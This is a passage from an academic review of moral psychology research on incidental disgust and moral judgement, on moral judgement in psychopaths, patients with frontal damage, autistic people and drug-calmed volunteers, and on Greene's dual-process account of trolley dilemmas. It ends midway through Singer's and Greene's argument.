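Wheatley and Haidt (2005), in *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, hypnotised 64 people highly susceptible to hypnosis. They told half to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read the word "take" and the other half to feel it at "often", and they told everyone to forget the instruction. The participants then read six short stories about wrongdoing, three with their own disgust word and three with the other. In one, a congressman who campaigns against corruption either "will take bribes" from the tobacco lobby or "is often bribed" by it. Participants rated how wrong each act was on a line, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100.

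Among the 45 people who had forgotten the instruction, the average rating was 64.67 without the disgust word and 73.94 with it. For the bribery story, it was 78.73 without the word and 91.28 with it. The hypnosis seems to have worked, because when assistants later invited everyone to "take a cookie", people whose disgust word was "take" took about half as many cookies as the others.

The difference was statistically significant in only two of the six stories, those about bribery and sex between second cousins. Ratings of a man who ate his dead dog did not change. May adds that disgust didn't change anybody's mind about whether bribery was wrong, since both averages were high. The cousin story is harder to dismiss, because its average rating rose from 43.29 to 67.63.

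A second experiment, with 63 people in the analysis, found a smaller effect. The disgust word raised the average wrongness rating from 69.62 to 73.42, and the rating for bribery from 78.88 to 83.86. But Wheatley and Haidt also added a story in which nobody does anything wrong. Dan, a student council representative, picks discussion topics that appeal to both professors and students. The disgust word raised his average wrongness rating from 2.7 to 14.0. One participant wrote, "It just seems like he's up to something", and another called him a "popularity-seeking snob".

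These comments fit Haidt's idea that people invent reasons for what they already feel, and the story is the most direct evidence that disgust can produce condemnation by itself. But it did so in only a minority of participants, since an average rating of 14 means that at most 28 per cent can have placed Dan in the upper half of the scale.

Simone Schnall, Haidt and two colleagues tried other methods in *Disgust as embodied moral judgment* (2008). They sprayed a foul smell, sat people at a filthy desk, asked them to recall something disgusting, or showed them a film scene in which a drug addict searches a filthy toilet. Disgusted people made harsher judgements in all four experiments, but with the desk, the memory and the film, only those who pay close attention to their own bodily sensations did so.

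In a pilot study for the same project, people who put their arms into a gooey substance judged no more harshly than anyone else. Schnall and her colleagues suggested that people discounted their disgust because its source was so obvious. Landy and Goodwin object that nobody has said how much disgust is too much, so this explanation could excuse any failure to find an effect.

In 2011 Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz gave 57 people a bitter herbal drink, fruit punch or water, and asked them to judge Wheatley and Haidt's original six stories. The people given the bitter drink judged much more harshly than either of the other groups. But after three exclusions the groups had only 15, 18 and 21 members, and averages from such small groups can easily differ by chance.

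Seidel and Prinz used sounds to link anger and disgust to different kinds of wrong. Irritating noise made people harsher only about harm and unfairness, and the sound of someone vomiting made them harsher only about "purity" violations, acts such as incest that seem to defile a person. In another experiment, uplifting classical music made people slightly more willing to praise good acts and to call them obligatory. May points out that an irritating noise might simply stop people from taking in the details of a story. He also notes that when these emotions moved an average verdict to the other side of the scale, the shift was only from about the midpoint to slightly past it.

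### The studies taken together

Landy and Goodwin collected every experiment they could find on incidental disgust and moral judgement, published or not. Of the 51 studies, which had 5,102 participants in total, 50 tested whether disgust makes people judge wrongdoing more harshly. To compare studies that used different scales, they calculated an effect size, *d*, for each one. This is the difference between the average ratings of the disgusted group and the comparison group, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings are spread. A positive *d* means the disgusted group judged more harshly.

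Their figures for the experiments described above vary a great deal:

| How the researchers induced disgust | Participants | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Hypnosis, first experiment | 45 | 0.53 |
| Hypnosis, second experiment | 63 | 0.25 |
| Foul smell | 120 | 0.75 |
| Filthy desk | 43 | 0.13 |
| Disgusting memory | 69 | 0.04 |
| Film scene | 133 | 0.27 |
| Gooey substance | 43 | −0.12 |
| Bitter drink | 54 | 1.16 |
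| Sound of vomiting | 113 | 0.43 |

The average effect across all 50 studies was *d* = 0.11. With an effect of this size, a randomly chosen disgusted person would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen undisgusted person about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. If ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 14 points, which is typical for Wheatley and Haidt's stories, the two groups would differ by about a point and a half. Landy and Goodwin calculate that disgust accounts for 0.3 per cent of the variation in people's judgements. They also calculate that a simple two-group experiment would need about 2,600 people to have a good chance of detecting such a small effect, but each of the 50 studies had fewer than 400.

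Even this small effect may not be real. The published studies averaged 0.17 and the unpublished ones 0.03, indistinguishable from zero. Journals are more likely to publish positive results, so the published studies probably exaggerate the effect. When Landy and Goodwin used a statistical method to estimate which studies were missing from the published record and add them in, the published average fell to −0.01. They chose a version of the method that tends to make large corrections, so the exact figure deserves little weight. But the four largest experiments, which had between 297 and 375 participants each, suggest much the same, with effects ranging from −0.20 to 0.03. Goodwin helped to run three of them.

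Landy and Goodwin also suspect that some of the experiments provoked moral disapproval along with disgust. People who watch an addict search a toilet may disapprove of him, and people at a filthy desk may resent the experimenter who put them there. They therefore treat 0.11 as an upper limit.

This is a serious problem for Prinz and Sauer, who rely largely on such experiments to argue that emotion is sufficient for moral judgement. It is also a problem for anyone who thinks that unrelated feelings regularly cause large errors in moral judgement, since these figures suggest that a bad smell in a courtroom would make a judge barely harsher.

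The evidence that disgust makes people condemn innocent acts is less clear. In 13 studies that included such acts, Landy and Goodwin found an average effect of 0.21. The unpublished studies again showed a smaller effect than the published ones, and their effect was not statistically significant. There are too few studies to settle the question.

### The bitter drink again

Disgusting tastes and smells had an average effect of 0.37, larger than that of other methods, and Schnall and her colleagues later suggested that these tastes and smells influence moral judgement especially strongly. But the average came from only eight results, including the very large effect in the bitter-drink experiment. Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues repeated that experiment on a much larger scale. Their 2020 paper, *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, reports 11 replications with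 1,137 participants at universities in the United States and Europe.

People rated the bitter drink 5.84 out of 7 on average for how disgusting it was, compared with 1.36 for water, but it hardly affected their verdicts. The average wrongness rating was 70.65 after the bitter drink, 68.94 after water and 71.29 after fruit punch. The difference between the bitter drink and water was small but statistically significant in one type of analysis. People were not significantly harsher after the bitter drink than after the fruit punch in any analysis, so if the drinks had any effect, disgust was probably not the cause.

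Ghelfi and colleagues found some support for one possible defence of the original result, that the effect disappears once people guess what the experiment is about. Among people who had not guessed, the average was 72.42 after the bitter drink and 67.90 after water. But the average after fruit punch was 72.15, almost the same as after the bitter drink.

Other unpleasant sensations may have as much influence as disgust. In *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016) had people judge offences while holding one hand in imitation vomit, ice water or water at room temperature. The ice-water group judged most harshly. In a second study, the vomit group recommended harsher punishment for purity violations than for other wrongs, and the ice-water group did the opposite. Disgust might therefore be specially linked to purity, but Landy and Goodwin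 had found almost identical effects for purity violations and other wrongs.

In *The null effect of recalling an experience to elicit disgust*, Matsuo, Mukai and Taknaka (2023) repeated part of a Japanese experiment that had found a large effect. They asked 498 people online to write about either something revolting or their previous day at home, and found no difference in moral judgements between the two groups. This is weak evidence about the effect of disgust, because at the end of the study people who had written about something revolting were no more disgusted than the others.

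Disgust doesn't seem to make people behave worse either. *Does Disgust Increase Unethical Behavior?* (2020) repeated three earlier experiments with a total of 1,239 people and found no effect in any of them.

### Disgusting table manners

Nichols tried to show that disgust can turn a convention into something like a moral rule, using the example of a dinner guest who spits into his napkin. In a second experiment, he used a questionnaire to measure how easily people feel disgust. The more easily disgusted half thought such breaches of etiquette more serious and less dependent on authority than the other half, but did not think them less permissible.

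May considers permissibility the core of a moral judgement, so this last result counts against Nichols. Nichols also compared groups of people without making anyone more disgusted, and easily disgusted people may differ from others in more than their disgust.

In 2009, Royzman and colleagues repeated the study with a much larger sample and could not reproduce Nichols's result. They gave people the disgust questionnaire two weeks before the stories so that neither task would influence answers to the other. They also found that people's verdicts on the spitting guest depended more on whether they thought he had negatively affected someone than on how disgusting they found him. These results don't refute Nichols's whole theory, because he also thinks that feelings explain which rules survive over generations, which a questionnaire about table manners can't test.

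### Emotions about the act itself

A bad smell or a bitter drink has nothing to do with the act being judged. The judge's disgust at the drains may barely affect her verdict, while her indignation at the builder affects it a great deal. Landy and Goodwin accept that emotional reactions to the stories themselves, which the experimenters did not control, could account for most of emotion's effect on verdicts. Someone already furious with a corrupt congressman may not become much harsher because the room smells.

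Haidt's model could also hold with a smaller role for emotion, because he counts emotions among moral intuitions but does not say that every intuition is an emotion. May agrees with him that quick, automatic intuitions produce most moral judgements, and denies only that these intuitions are feelings.

People who are easily disgusted tend to judge more harshly. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined studies of 72,443 people and found a correlation of 0.23, which means that sensitivity to disgust predicts about 5 per cent of the variation in moral judgements. This is a much stronger link than the experiments found, but a correlation doesn't show that disgust causes harshness. Strict people may notice other people's dirty habits more, and so feel disgusted more often. Landy and Piazza (2019), in *Re-evaluating moral disgust*, found that sensitivity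 to many other feelings also predicts extreme judgements, including judgements that have nothing to do with morality. Easily disgusted people may therefore just react more strongly in general.

In a 2011 study by Royzman, Goodwin and Leeman, participants read about people who could prevent serious harm only by committing incest. The study tested whether participants who felt more disgust at the incest than sympathy for the people it would help would oppose it. Participants' beliefs about which choice would do the least harm predicted their verdicts better than the balance of these feelings did. This supports May's view that people judge by working out consequences, though sympathy may have influenced how much harm they saw.

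Anger is more closely connected with moral judgement than disgust is. *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality* reports that in one study, anger was the negative emotion most strongly associated with judging an act immoral. A second study separated immorality from possible exposure to germs by including disgusting but good acts, such as a nurse changing an elderly patient's soiled sheets. The link between disgust and immorality then largely disappeared. But the association between anger and moral judgement doesn't establish whether the feeling or the belief that comes with it produces the verdict.

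## Moral judgement in people with impaired emotion

Experimenters can make people only slightly more disgusted or angry, and only for a few minutes. Illness and injury can change a person's emotions far more. If moral judgement needs emotion, people who lack the relevant emotions should make moral judgements badly or not at all.

Studying people with impaired emotion has two limitations as a test of whether moral judgement needs emotion. First, no known condition removes every emotion. Psychopaths feel little guilt but still get angry, so a psychopath who judged well would show only that guilt is unnecessary. Second, conditions that weaken emotion usually do other damage too, for example to attention or planning, which could also explain poor judgement.

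It also matters when the person lost the emotion. Someone who lost it at forty had already learned right from wrong, so her case can't show whether children need emotion to learn it. The groups that researchers have studied therefore test different versions of the claim that moral judgement needs emotion:

| Group | Impairment | Versions tested |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopaths | Little guilt, empathy or fear, usually since childhood | Learning, understanding, acting |
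| Adults with frontal brain damage or dementia | Blunted emotion after a normal upbringing | Making, acting |
| People with frontal damage since infancy | Blunted emotion from the start | Learning |
| Autistic people | Difficulty working out what others feel | Learning and understanding, if these need empathy |
| People with alexithymia | Difficulty identifying their own feelings | Making |
| Volunteers who take a calming drug | Less anxiety for a few hours | Making |

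### Psychopathy and the moral/conventional task

In *The Mask of Sanity* (1941), the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley gave the classic description of psychopaths as charming, dishonest and remorseless people who could talk well about morality while ignoring it. Researchers now usually diagnose psychopathy in prisoners with a checklist that the psychologist Robert Hare developed. A trained rater interviews the prisoner, reads his file and scores him on 20 items, including lack of guilt, impulsiveness and an inflated sense of his own importance. Psychopathy is a matter of degree, and many studies use questionnaires to measure milder forms of these traits in students, who may have little in common with a violent prisoner.

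The best-known evidence that psychopaths don't understand morality comes from the moral/conventional task. An experimenter describes a forbidden act and asks whether it would be acceptable if someone in authority allowed it. *Psychopaths and blame* (Levy, 2014) reports that children as young as three think permission would make talking in class acceptable, but not hitting.

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair asked ten psychopaths and ten other inmates of secure hospitals in England whether acts such as hitting and talking in class would be wrong even if someone in authority allowed them. He expected the psychopaths to say that permission would make hitting acceptable, just as it would talking in class. Instead, they tended to say that every act was wrong no matter who allowed it. They also mentioned the victims' suffering less often than the other inmates did.

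Blair proposed that most children find other people's distress unpleasant, and so come to see hurting people as bad in itself. On this account, a child who isn't bothered by others' distress learns only that adults forbid hitting. If he later becomes an inmate who wants to show that he respects the rules, he doesn't know which ones to be strict about, so he is strict about all of them. But an inmate who understood the difference between acts that are bad in themselves and acts that are only forbidden might also condemn everything because it seemed the safest answer. A second study by Blair and colleagues in the same year only partly replicated the result.

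In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) asked 109 offenders to identify which acts on a list were morally wrong. They told the offenders that the community regarded only half of the acts as wrong, so condemning everything would not help. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the offenders sorted the acts, but IQ did. May reports that those who scored high on the emotional and antisocial items of the psychopathy checklist did worse. The emotional deficit may therefore matter even though the overall diagnosis doesn't.

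A prisoner could pass this test just by knowing what other people consider immoral. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study of American volunteers that separated this knowledge from personal standards by asking some participants whether they personally found an act acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggest that people with stronger psychopathic traits differ from others in both their own standards and their understanding of society's.

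Children may provide better evidence than prisoners. *Callous-Unemotional Traits Moderate Anticipated Guilt and Wrongness Judgments to Everyday Moral Transgressions* reviews studies of young people who show little guilt or empathy. These young people tend to say that if an authority permits it, hitting someone is as acceptable as leaving the classroom. Blair had expected his inmates to make this mistake, and someone trying to make a good impression would be unlikely to make it.

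Researchers writing for SPSP, the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, report that juvenile offenders with psychopathic traits show a wider range of abnormal moral views than adults with such traits. They suggest that the adults have either matured or become better at giving acceptable answers. If the adults have matured, a lack of emotion may slow moral learning without preventing it.

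### Other tests of psychopaths' judgement

Most studies of psychopaths' moral judgement have used other tests. In some, people decide whether to harm one person to save several. Others draw on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral reasoning develops in stages, from avoiding punishment, through respect for authority, to principles such as human rights. In Kohlberg's best-known story, a man can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug. Participants' scores depend on which reasons they consider important, not on whether they think he should steal it.

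Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass*, combined 27 samples totalling 4,376 people. The correlation between psychopathy and abnormal moral judgement was only 0.14, so psychopathy accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in people's answers. The correlation was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones. Marshall and colleagues counted willingness to sacrifice one person to save several as abnormal, though many philosophers think it is right.

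On the Kohlberg tests alone, the average correlation was 0.10, small enough to be due to chance. The results varied a lot. On one popular questionnaire, people with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to moral principles, but in a 1977 study psychopaths reasoned at a higher level than other people. Marshall and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that psychopaths understand morality but don't care enough to act on it. Their analysis didn't include the moral/conventional task, so it can't settle the argument over Blair's result.

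Psychopaths may have trouble with only some moral judgements. In *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, Cardinale and Marsh (2015) asked 40 volunteers, mostly students, how acceptable it would be to say various things to another person. Those with stronger psychopathic traits were more willing to accept frightening remarks such as "You better watch your back", but they cared roughly as much as the others about whether an act harms someone. Cardinale and Marsh then wrote new stories that varied fear and physical injury separately, and again found that psychopathic traits mainly affected judgements about causing fear.

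They connect this with evidence that psychopaths feel little fear and have trouble recognising it in others. One imprisoned sex offender explained why he felt no empathy for his frightened victims: "I've been frightened myself, and it wasn't unpleasant." He knew they were afraid but didn't understand why that mattered. This fits the understanding version of the necessity claim, on which a person without emotion can't grasp what makes an act wrong. A rationalist could reply that the man didn't know how bad fear is for most people, and that anyone who reasons from false beliefs will reach false conclusions. But most people learn how bad fear is by being afraid, so on either view emotion contributes something hard to replace.

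### Whether the underlying problem is emotional

May argues that psychopaths' poor reasoning can explain any abnormality in their moral judgement. They are impulsive and easily distracted, overrate themselves and learn little from punishment. He retells Hare's story of a burglar who beat an old man for screaming, then lay down to rest in the house and woke to find the police there. Someone who plans this badly for himself may also overlook what he is doing to others.

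According to a related theory about attention, the response modulation hypothesis, psychopaths find it hard to change course once they are set on doing something. Smith and Lilienfeld review this theory in *The Response Modulation Hypothesis of Psychopathy* (2015). A psychopathic mugger concentrating on the wallet, for example, may hardly notice the victim's face. In 2010 Joseph Newman and colleagues found that when a task made psychopathic prisoners attend to the threat of an electric shock, they reacted to it much as other prisoners did. They seemed fearless only when attending to something else. If this is typical, some of psychopaths' emotional deficit results from a problem with attention.

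These theories explain reckless behaviour better than they explain callousness. Many people with attention disorders are impulsive and distractible, but they feel guilty when they hurt someone. May's own summary of the prison study also weakens his argument, because the checklist's emotional items predicted poor performance. He argues more convincingly that psychopathy begins early in life and so can't show whether an adult who has learned right from wrong still needs emotion to make moral judgements.

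### Elliot and other patients with frontal damage

Damasio's patient Elliot was a successful businessman in his thirties when surgeons removed a tumour from behind his forehead, along with damaged tissue from his frontal lobes. His memory, language and intelligence remained excellent, but he could no longer organise a day's work. He lost his job, put his savings into a venture with a disreputable partner and went bankrupt, and his marriage ended. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio reports showing him pictures of burning houses and people about to drown. Elliot said such things had once upset him but no longer did.

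Yet Elliot did very well on laboratory tests of moral and social reasoning. On Kohlberg's moral dilemmas he reached a level that most adults never reach. He could list many sensible ways to deal with an awkward situation, but said afterwards that he still wouldn't know what to do. Damasio argues that bodily feelings, which he calls somatic markers, normally steer people away from options that have turned out badly before. Without these feelings, Elliot could compare options endlessly and never settle on one.

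Elliot's case is strong evidence that an adult can reach moral verdicts with very little emotion. It is less clear that he had a moral problem at all. His ruin came mostly from bad judgement about work and money, not from cruelty or dishonesty, so he differs greatly from a psychopath.

In 2007, Michael Koenigs, Damasio and others tested six patients with damage to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. The patients felt less guilt and embarrassment than most people. They judged most of the 50 stories they were given as other people did, and condemned harming someone for selfish reasons. But they were more likely to approve of the harm in a small group of agonising dilemmas, such as smothering a crying baby so that enemy soldiers won't find and kill everyone in hiding. This result is often cited to support the theory that emotion and calculation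 compete in such dilemmas.

Heinzelmann, Ugazio and Tobler (2012), in *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*, conclude that emotions cause at least some moral judgements. They cite a study that measured how much people sweated while considering dilemmas in which harming one person would save others. Healthy people who sweated more were less willing to approve of the harm, while patients with frontal damage approved of it without this response. May replies that blunted emotion may have made the patients pay less attention to the victim. He adds that they were still making moral judgements, and that utilitarians, who want to save as many people as possible, would say the patients were right.

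Emotion seems to affect what people conclude about a few terrible choices, but the patients could still reach a conclusion without the usual emotion. Heinzelmann and colleagues mention that damage to this area makes some people react more strongly to things that happen to them, so these patients do not simply lack feelings.

Frontotemporal dementia, which destroys tissue in the frontal and temporal lobes, often blunts emotion and leads to antisocial behaviour. In 2005 Mario Mendez and colleagues found that patients with this dementia still knew ordinary moral rules but were unusually likely to say they would push a man to his death to save five others. In another study that year, Mendez and colleagues interviewed patients who had begun to steal, drive recklessly or assault people. The patients said they knew their actions were wrong and claimed to regret them, but showed little concern about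 the consequences.

Damage in infancy has much worse effects than damage in adulthood. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues, including Damasio, described two young adults with early frontal damage. One had been run over by a vehicle at fifteen months, and the other had had a tumour removed at three months. Both grew up in stable homes but lied, stole and showed no remorse. Unlike Elliot, they also did badly on Kohlberg's test, reasoning mainly about how to avoid punishment. Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues later studied a larger group of people with early damage and found them unusually willing to approve of harming others for personal gain.

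The contrast between Elliot and these two people is some of the best evidence that people need emotion to learn right from wrong. It isn't conclusive, because early damage to the frontal lobes also makes it harder to plan and to learn from mistakes. The two might have failed to learn right from wrong for the same reasons that they failed to learn to manage money.

### Autism and alexithymia

In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), the philosopher Jeanette Kennett argues that people can become moral without empathy. Many autistic people find it hard to imagine what others are thinking and feeling. Some have described working out, step by step, how their actions affect others, because they think they ought to treat people properly. Psychopaths are often better at reading others but have no concern for treating them properly. Kennett concludes that moral agency depends on caring about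 reasons, as Kant thought, rather than on the sympathy Hume described.

The usual objection is that autistic people and psychopaths have trouble with different parts of empathy. An autistic woman may fail to notice that a colleague is upset but feel very sorry for her once someone points it out, whereas a psychopath may notice straight away and not care. May reports that many autistic children draw the moral/conventional distinction, as one would expect if other people's distress still moves them. Hume's followers can then say that autistic people have the sympathy that matters and are just slower to see when it applies.

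Victoria McGeer objects that even the concern for reasons that Kennett describes may rest on emotion. Some autistic people are strongly attached to order and consistency, and become distressed when someone breaks a rule. Kant might accept this, since he thought reason itself produces a feeling of respect. Frédérique de Vignemont and Uta Frith worry that someone who follows rules strictly may care more about the rules than about the people they protect.

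Kennett shows that a person can be moral without being good at reading other people's feelings. But the people she describes care deeply about acting rightly, so her examples don't show that anyone can be moral without emotion.

Alexithymia, or difficulty identifying and describing one's own feelings, is common among autistic people but also affects many others. In 2015 Rebecca Brewer and colleagues asked autistic and non-autistic adults to judge how acceptable emotionally charged remarks were, as in Cardinale and Marsh's first study. Alexithymia predicted the judgements of non-autistic people but not those of autistic people, who seemed not to rely on emotional information.

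If this is right, people may reach moral verdicts in more than one way. Most rely partly on what they feel, so their verdicts change when they can't tell what they feel, but some rely on other information. This supports part of Kennett's view and is a problem for Prinz, who thinks all moral judgements are emotional. But people with alexithymia usually have emotions and only struggle to name them, so the study can't show how people would judge without emotions.

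### A drug that reduces anxiety

A drug can change the emotions of people who have no disorder. In *Negative emotionality downregulation affects moral choice but not moral judgement of harm*, Martinez, Chou and colleagues (2024) gave 41 healthy young adults a small dose of the anti-anxiety drug lorazepam on one day and a placebo on another. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which pill was which. Two hours after each pill, participants decided whether it was permissible to harm one person in order to save several. When the harm involved physical contact, such as pushing someone, they approved of it in 40 per cent of cases on lorazepam and 34 per cent on the placebo.

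In a second experiment, 31 new participants judged whether each act was permissible for other people and for themselves. Lorazepam raised approval of their own actions from 40 to 48 per cent. Approval of other people's actions hardly changed, at 51 per cent without the drug and 52 per cent with it. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues, 2013) had earlier reported a similar difference in French students with psychopathic traits.

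Martinez and colleagues call answers about oneself "moral choice" and answers about others "moral judgement". These labels are misleading because both questions were about what is permissible, which makes both answers moral judgements in the sense used here. The experiment suggests that calming people changes their judgements about what they themselves may do, but it doesn't show that anxiety influences only choices.

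The evidence is also thin. In the second experiment, participants' judgements about themselves changed by a statistically significant amount only when the researchers combined all the types of dilemma. On lorazepam, approval of causing harm indirectly, for example by flipping a switch, fell from 64 to 48 per cent in the first experiment but rose from 44 to 61 per cent in the second when people judged their own actions. Neither change was statistically significant, and such large swings in opposite directions suggest that the samples were too small.

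Martinez and colleagues also cite research in which propranolol, a heart drug that reduces bodily arousal, made people less willing to harm one person to save several. Dampening emotion therefore doesn't always change moral judgements in the same direction. Martinez and colleagues acknowledge that lorazepam may work by weakening empathy as well as anxiety.

### Judging an act wrong without being moved

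Some of these patients seem to know that an act is wrong but not care. If so, they are counterexamples to internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong must be at least slightly motivated not to do it. Externalists say the motivation comes from something other than the judgement, such as a desire to do what is right, which a person could lack. Hume's argument from motivation is strongest if internalism is true.

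In 2003 the philosopher Adina Roskies cited patients like Elliot to argue for externalism. These patients learned moral words in the normal way, still apply them correctly and have no reason to lie. But they don't sweat at upsetting pictures as other people do, and they often fail to act on what they say. Roskies concludes that they make real moral judgements that don't motivate them.

She also criticises a common way of rescuing internalism. Michael Smith holds that a moral judgement motivates anyone who is practically rational. But if being practically rational partly means being motivated by one's moral judgements, Smith's claim is true by definition and we learn nothing from it about these patients. May sees no threat to rationalism here, since rationalists can accept that moral judgements can fail to motivate people who are not fully rational.

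Kennett and Cordelia Fine replied in 2008 that Roskies had not shown a lack of moral motivation. Sweating at a picture is different from being motivated, and some patients who don't sweat when they merely look at a picture do sweat when they have to describe it. Elliot mostly failed to plan, and he may have wanted to do the right thing but never got round to it. Kennett and Fine point out that laboratory tests usually have patients judge what someone in a story should do, whereas internalism is most plausible for the thought "I must not do this now". Nobody has shown that these patients have that thought without being motivated to act on it.

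The lorazepam experiment gives some support to this last point. If calming people changes their judgements about themselves but not about others, a patient's good answers about other people can't show what he thinks when he has to act.

Psychopaths are more obviously unmoved, but it is harder to tell whether they mean what they say. Kennett and Fine think that psychopaths don't fully grasp moral concepts, so a psychopath who says stealing is wrong is only repeating what others call wrong. Studies of the moral/conventional task give mixed evidence for this. It would also be circular for an internalist to treat a psychopath's indifference as proof that he isn't really making a moral judgement, because then no case could count against internalism.

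The dementia patients who knew that stealing was wrong and did it anyway may be better counterexamples, since they had understood morality for decades. But they said they regretted stealing, which suggests they had at least a weak motive not to steal that a sudden impulse overrode. Nobody has yet described a person who clearly understands that an act is wrong, says so sincerely and is completely indifferent, though Roskies's patients make it much easier to believe that such a person could exist.

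### Whether psychopaths have a different emotional outlook

Tovar-Bohórquez (2026), in *Introduction to the Emotional Grammar of Psychopaths*, argues that psychopaths have emotional dispositions of a different kind, whereas Blair, Kennett and May all assume that they lack something. He calls the main disposition "indolent sympathy". Someone with it understands other people's feelings, can be charming and seem concerned, and uses that understanding to control people. In the worst form, he responds with cruelty where others would feel compassion. Tovar-Bohórquez compares these dispositions to a grammar that is organised differently but still works.

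Tovar-Bohórquez also distinguishes first-order moral judgements, which express what a person is emotionally committed to, from second-order ones, which repeat what society approves of. When a psychopath says that lying is wrong, he is usually making a second-order judgement to win trust or avoid punishment. Tovar-Bohórquez says we should look mainly at how a psychopath behaves to find out what he really thinks.

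This explains how a psychopath can pass a test of moral knowledge and leave prison unchanged. It also explains deliberate manipulation better than the idea that he is just cold. But behaviour is a poor guide to what people judge to be right. Leontius cursed himself as he ran up to look at the corpses, but if we went by his behaviour, we would conclude that he approved of looking. People who break their diets or cheat on their partners often sincerely condemn themselves.

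May cites evidence against the claim that psychopaths read other people accurately. An analysis of 20 studies found that people with psychopathy and related disorders have difficulty recognising sad and frightened faces, though they may still understand what other people believe and want. Even if Tovar-Bohórquez is right that psychopaths have their own emotional outlook, it isn't obvious that this outlook is a moral one. A confidence trickster has goals and follows rules that help him achieve them, but he need not think anyone ought to be cheated.

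### What follows for each version of the necessity claim

The best-supported version of the claim that moral judgement needs emotion is that people need emotion to learn it. People with frontal damage from infancy and children with little guilt or empathy both show poor moral understanding, while adults who lose their emotions later mostly keep what they learned. This makes it likely that people normally learn moral judgement through emotion. Emotion may not be the only way to learn it, since many adult psychopaths can identify moral wrongs, however they learned to.

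The making version is hard to defend if it means that every verdict needs a feeling. Prinz can say that the tired judge is still disposed to get angry about bribery, but this is harder to say of Elliot, who had apparently lost many of his emotional dispositions along with the feelings. A weaker version is still defensible, in which emotion changes some verdicts, especially about whether to harm someone for the sake of others. Defenders of the strong version can also reply that Elliot still had some emotions, and that no known patient lacks them entirely.

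The claim that moral understanding needs emotion is the hardest to test, because people can learn to give the right answers. The best evidence for it is that psychopathic traits are linked specifically to judgements about causing fear in others. The sex offender who didn't mind being afraid could probably have answered questions about the law of assault correctly, but he seems not to have understood why what he did to his victims was so bad.

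The behaviour of psychopaths and dementia patients suggests that people with blunted emotions often fail to do what they say is right. Impulsiveness could explain some of this. Elliot's case suggests that emotion also matters for non-moral decisions, so its role in moral action may be part of its role in action in general.

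## Emotional reaction and calculation when one life is weighed against several

Joshua Greene, an American psychologist and philosopher, thinks that emotion and calculation compete when someone can save several people only by killing one. Part of the evidence for his theory comes from the patients with frontal damage who were unusually ready to approve of smothering the baby. Greene and the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer have used the theory to argue that some very common moral judgements deserve little trust.

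Most of the research uses two stories that come from the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workmen. You can pull a lever to send it down a siding, where it will kill one workman instead. In the footbridge dilemma, you are on a bridge over the track next to a very large man. The only way to save the five is to push him in front of the trolley, which will kill him but stop it.

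One person dies instead of five in both stories, yet most people approve of pulling the lever and disapprove of pushing the man. May reports that people in many cultures reject pushing. Researchers call approval of the sacrifice a utilitarian judgement, because it favours the outcome with the fewest deaths. They call disapproval a deontological judgement, after theories such as Kant's, according to which some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. The labels apply only to the verdict, since the person giving it may never have heard of either theory.

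### Greene's dual-process theory

Greene explains the footbridge verdict as a conflict between two processes. When someone imagines pushing the man, the thought of hurting him at close quarters sets off a quick, automatic emotional reaction against doing it. Slower, more deliberate reasoning about the number of deaths favours pushing. The person approves of pushing only if this reasoning overrides the emotional reaction, which in most people it doesn't. Pulling a lever provokes little or no such reaction, so in the switch dilemma people usually judge by comparing the number of lives.

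Greene and four colleagues published the first brain-scan study of these dilemmas in 2001. They divided the dilemmas into "personal" ones, like the footbridge, and "impersonal" ones, like the switch. In a personal dilemma, someone seriously injures a particular person in a way that doesn't just redirect an existing threat. Quinlan and Cohen (2025) recount in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* that personal dilemmas produced more activity in areas that researchers then linked to emotion, including the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead. Impersonal dilemmas produced more activity in areas linked to working memory, which holds information in mind. People also took especially long to call the harmful act in a personal dilemma appropriate, as one would expect if they had to overcome a reaction against it.

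This study compared kinds of story rather than the answers people gave, so it suggests that thinking about pushing someone is more emotional than thinking about pulling a lever, but not that the emotion makes people refuse. *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (Greene, Nystrom and colleagues, 2004) came closer to testing whether it does, by comparing different answers to difficult personal dilemmas, such as the crying baby. Brain areas associated with abstract reasoning and self-control were more active when people approved of the sacrifice, but so was an area the researchers had linked to emotion. They conceded that it was too simple to associate utilitarian judgement wholly with cognition and the opposite judgement wholly with emotion.

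Brain scans can show only that brain activity and moral verdicts are correlated. *Cognitive Load Selectively Interferes with Utilitarian Moral Judgment* (Greene, Morelli and colleagues, 2008) tested whether deliberation causes utilitarian judgements. In the study, 82 people read dilemmas that appeared on a screen letter by letter, sometimes while also watching a stream of digits underneath and pressing a key whenever they saw a 5. The extra task slowed people down when they approved of the sacrifice but not when they refused. The theory also predicted that people would approve less often under the extra task, but they did not. Perhaps distracted people just took longer to complete the same reasoning.

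### The argument against trusting the refusal to push

Singer, in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), and Greene, in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008), draw a moral conclusion from this research. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People refuse to push the man because of an emotional reaction to harming someone at close quarters.
2. Whether a harm happens at close quarters or at a distance makes no moral difference.
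3. So the refusal depends on something that makes no moral difference.
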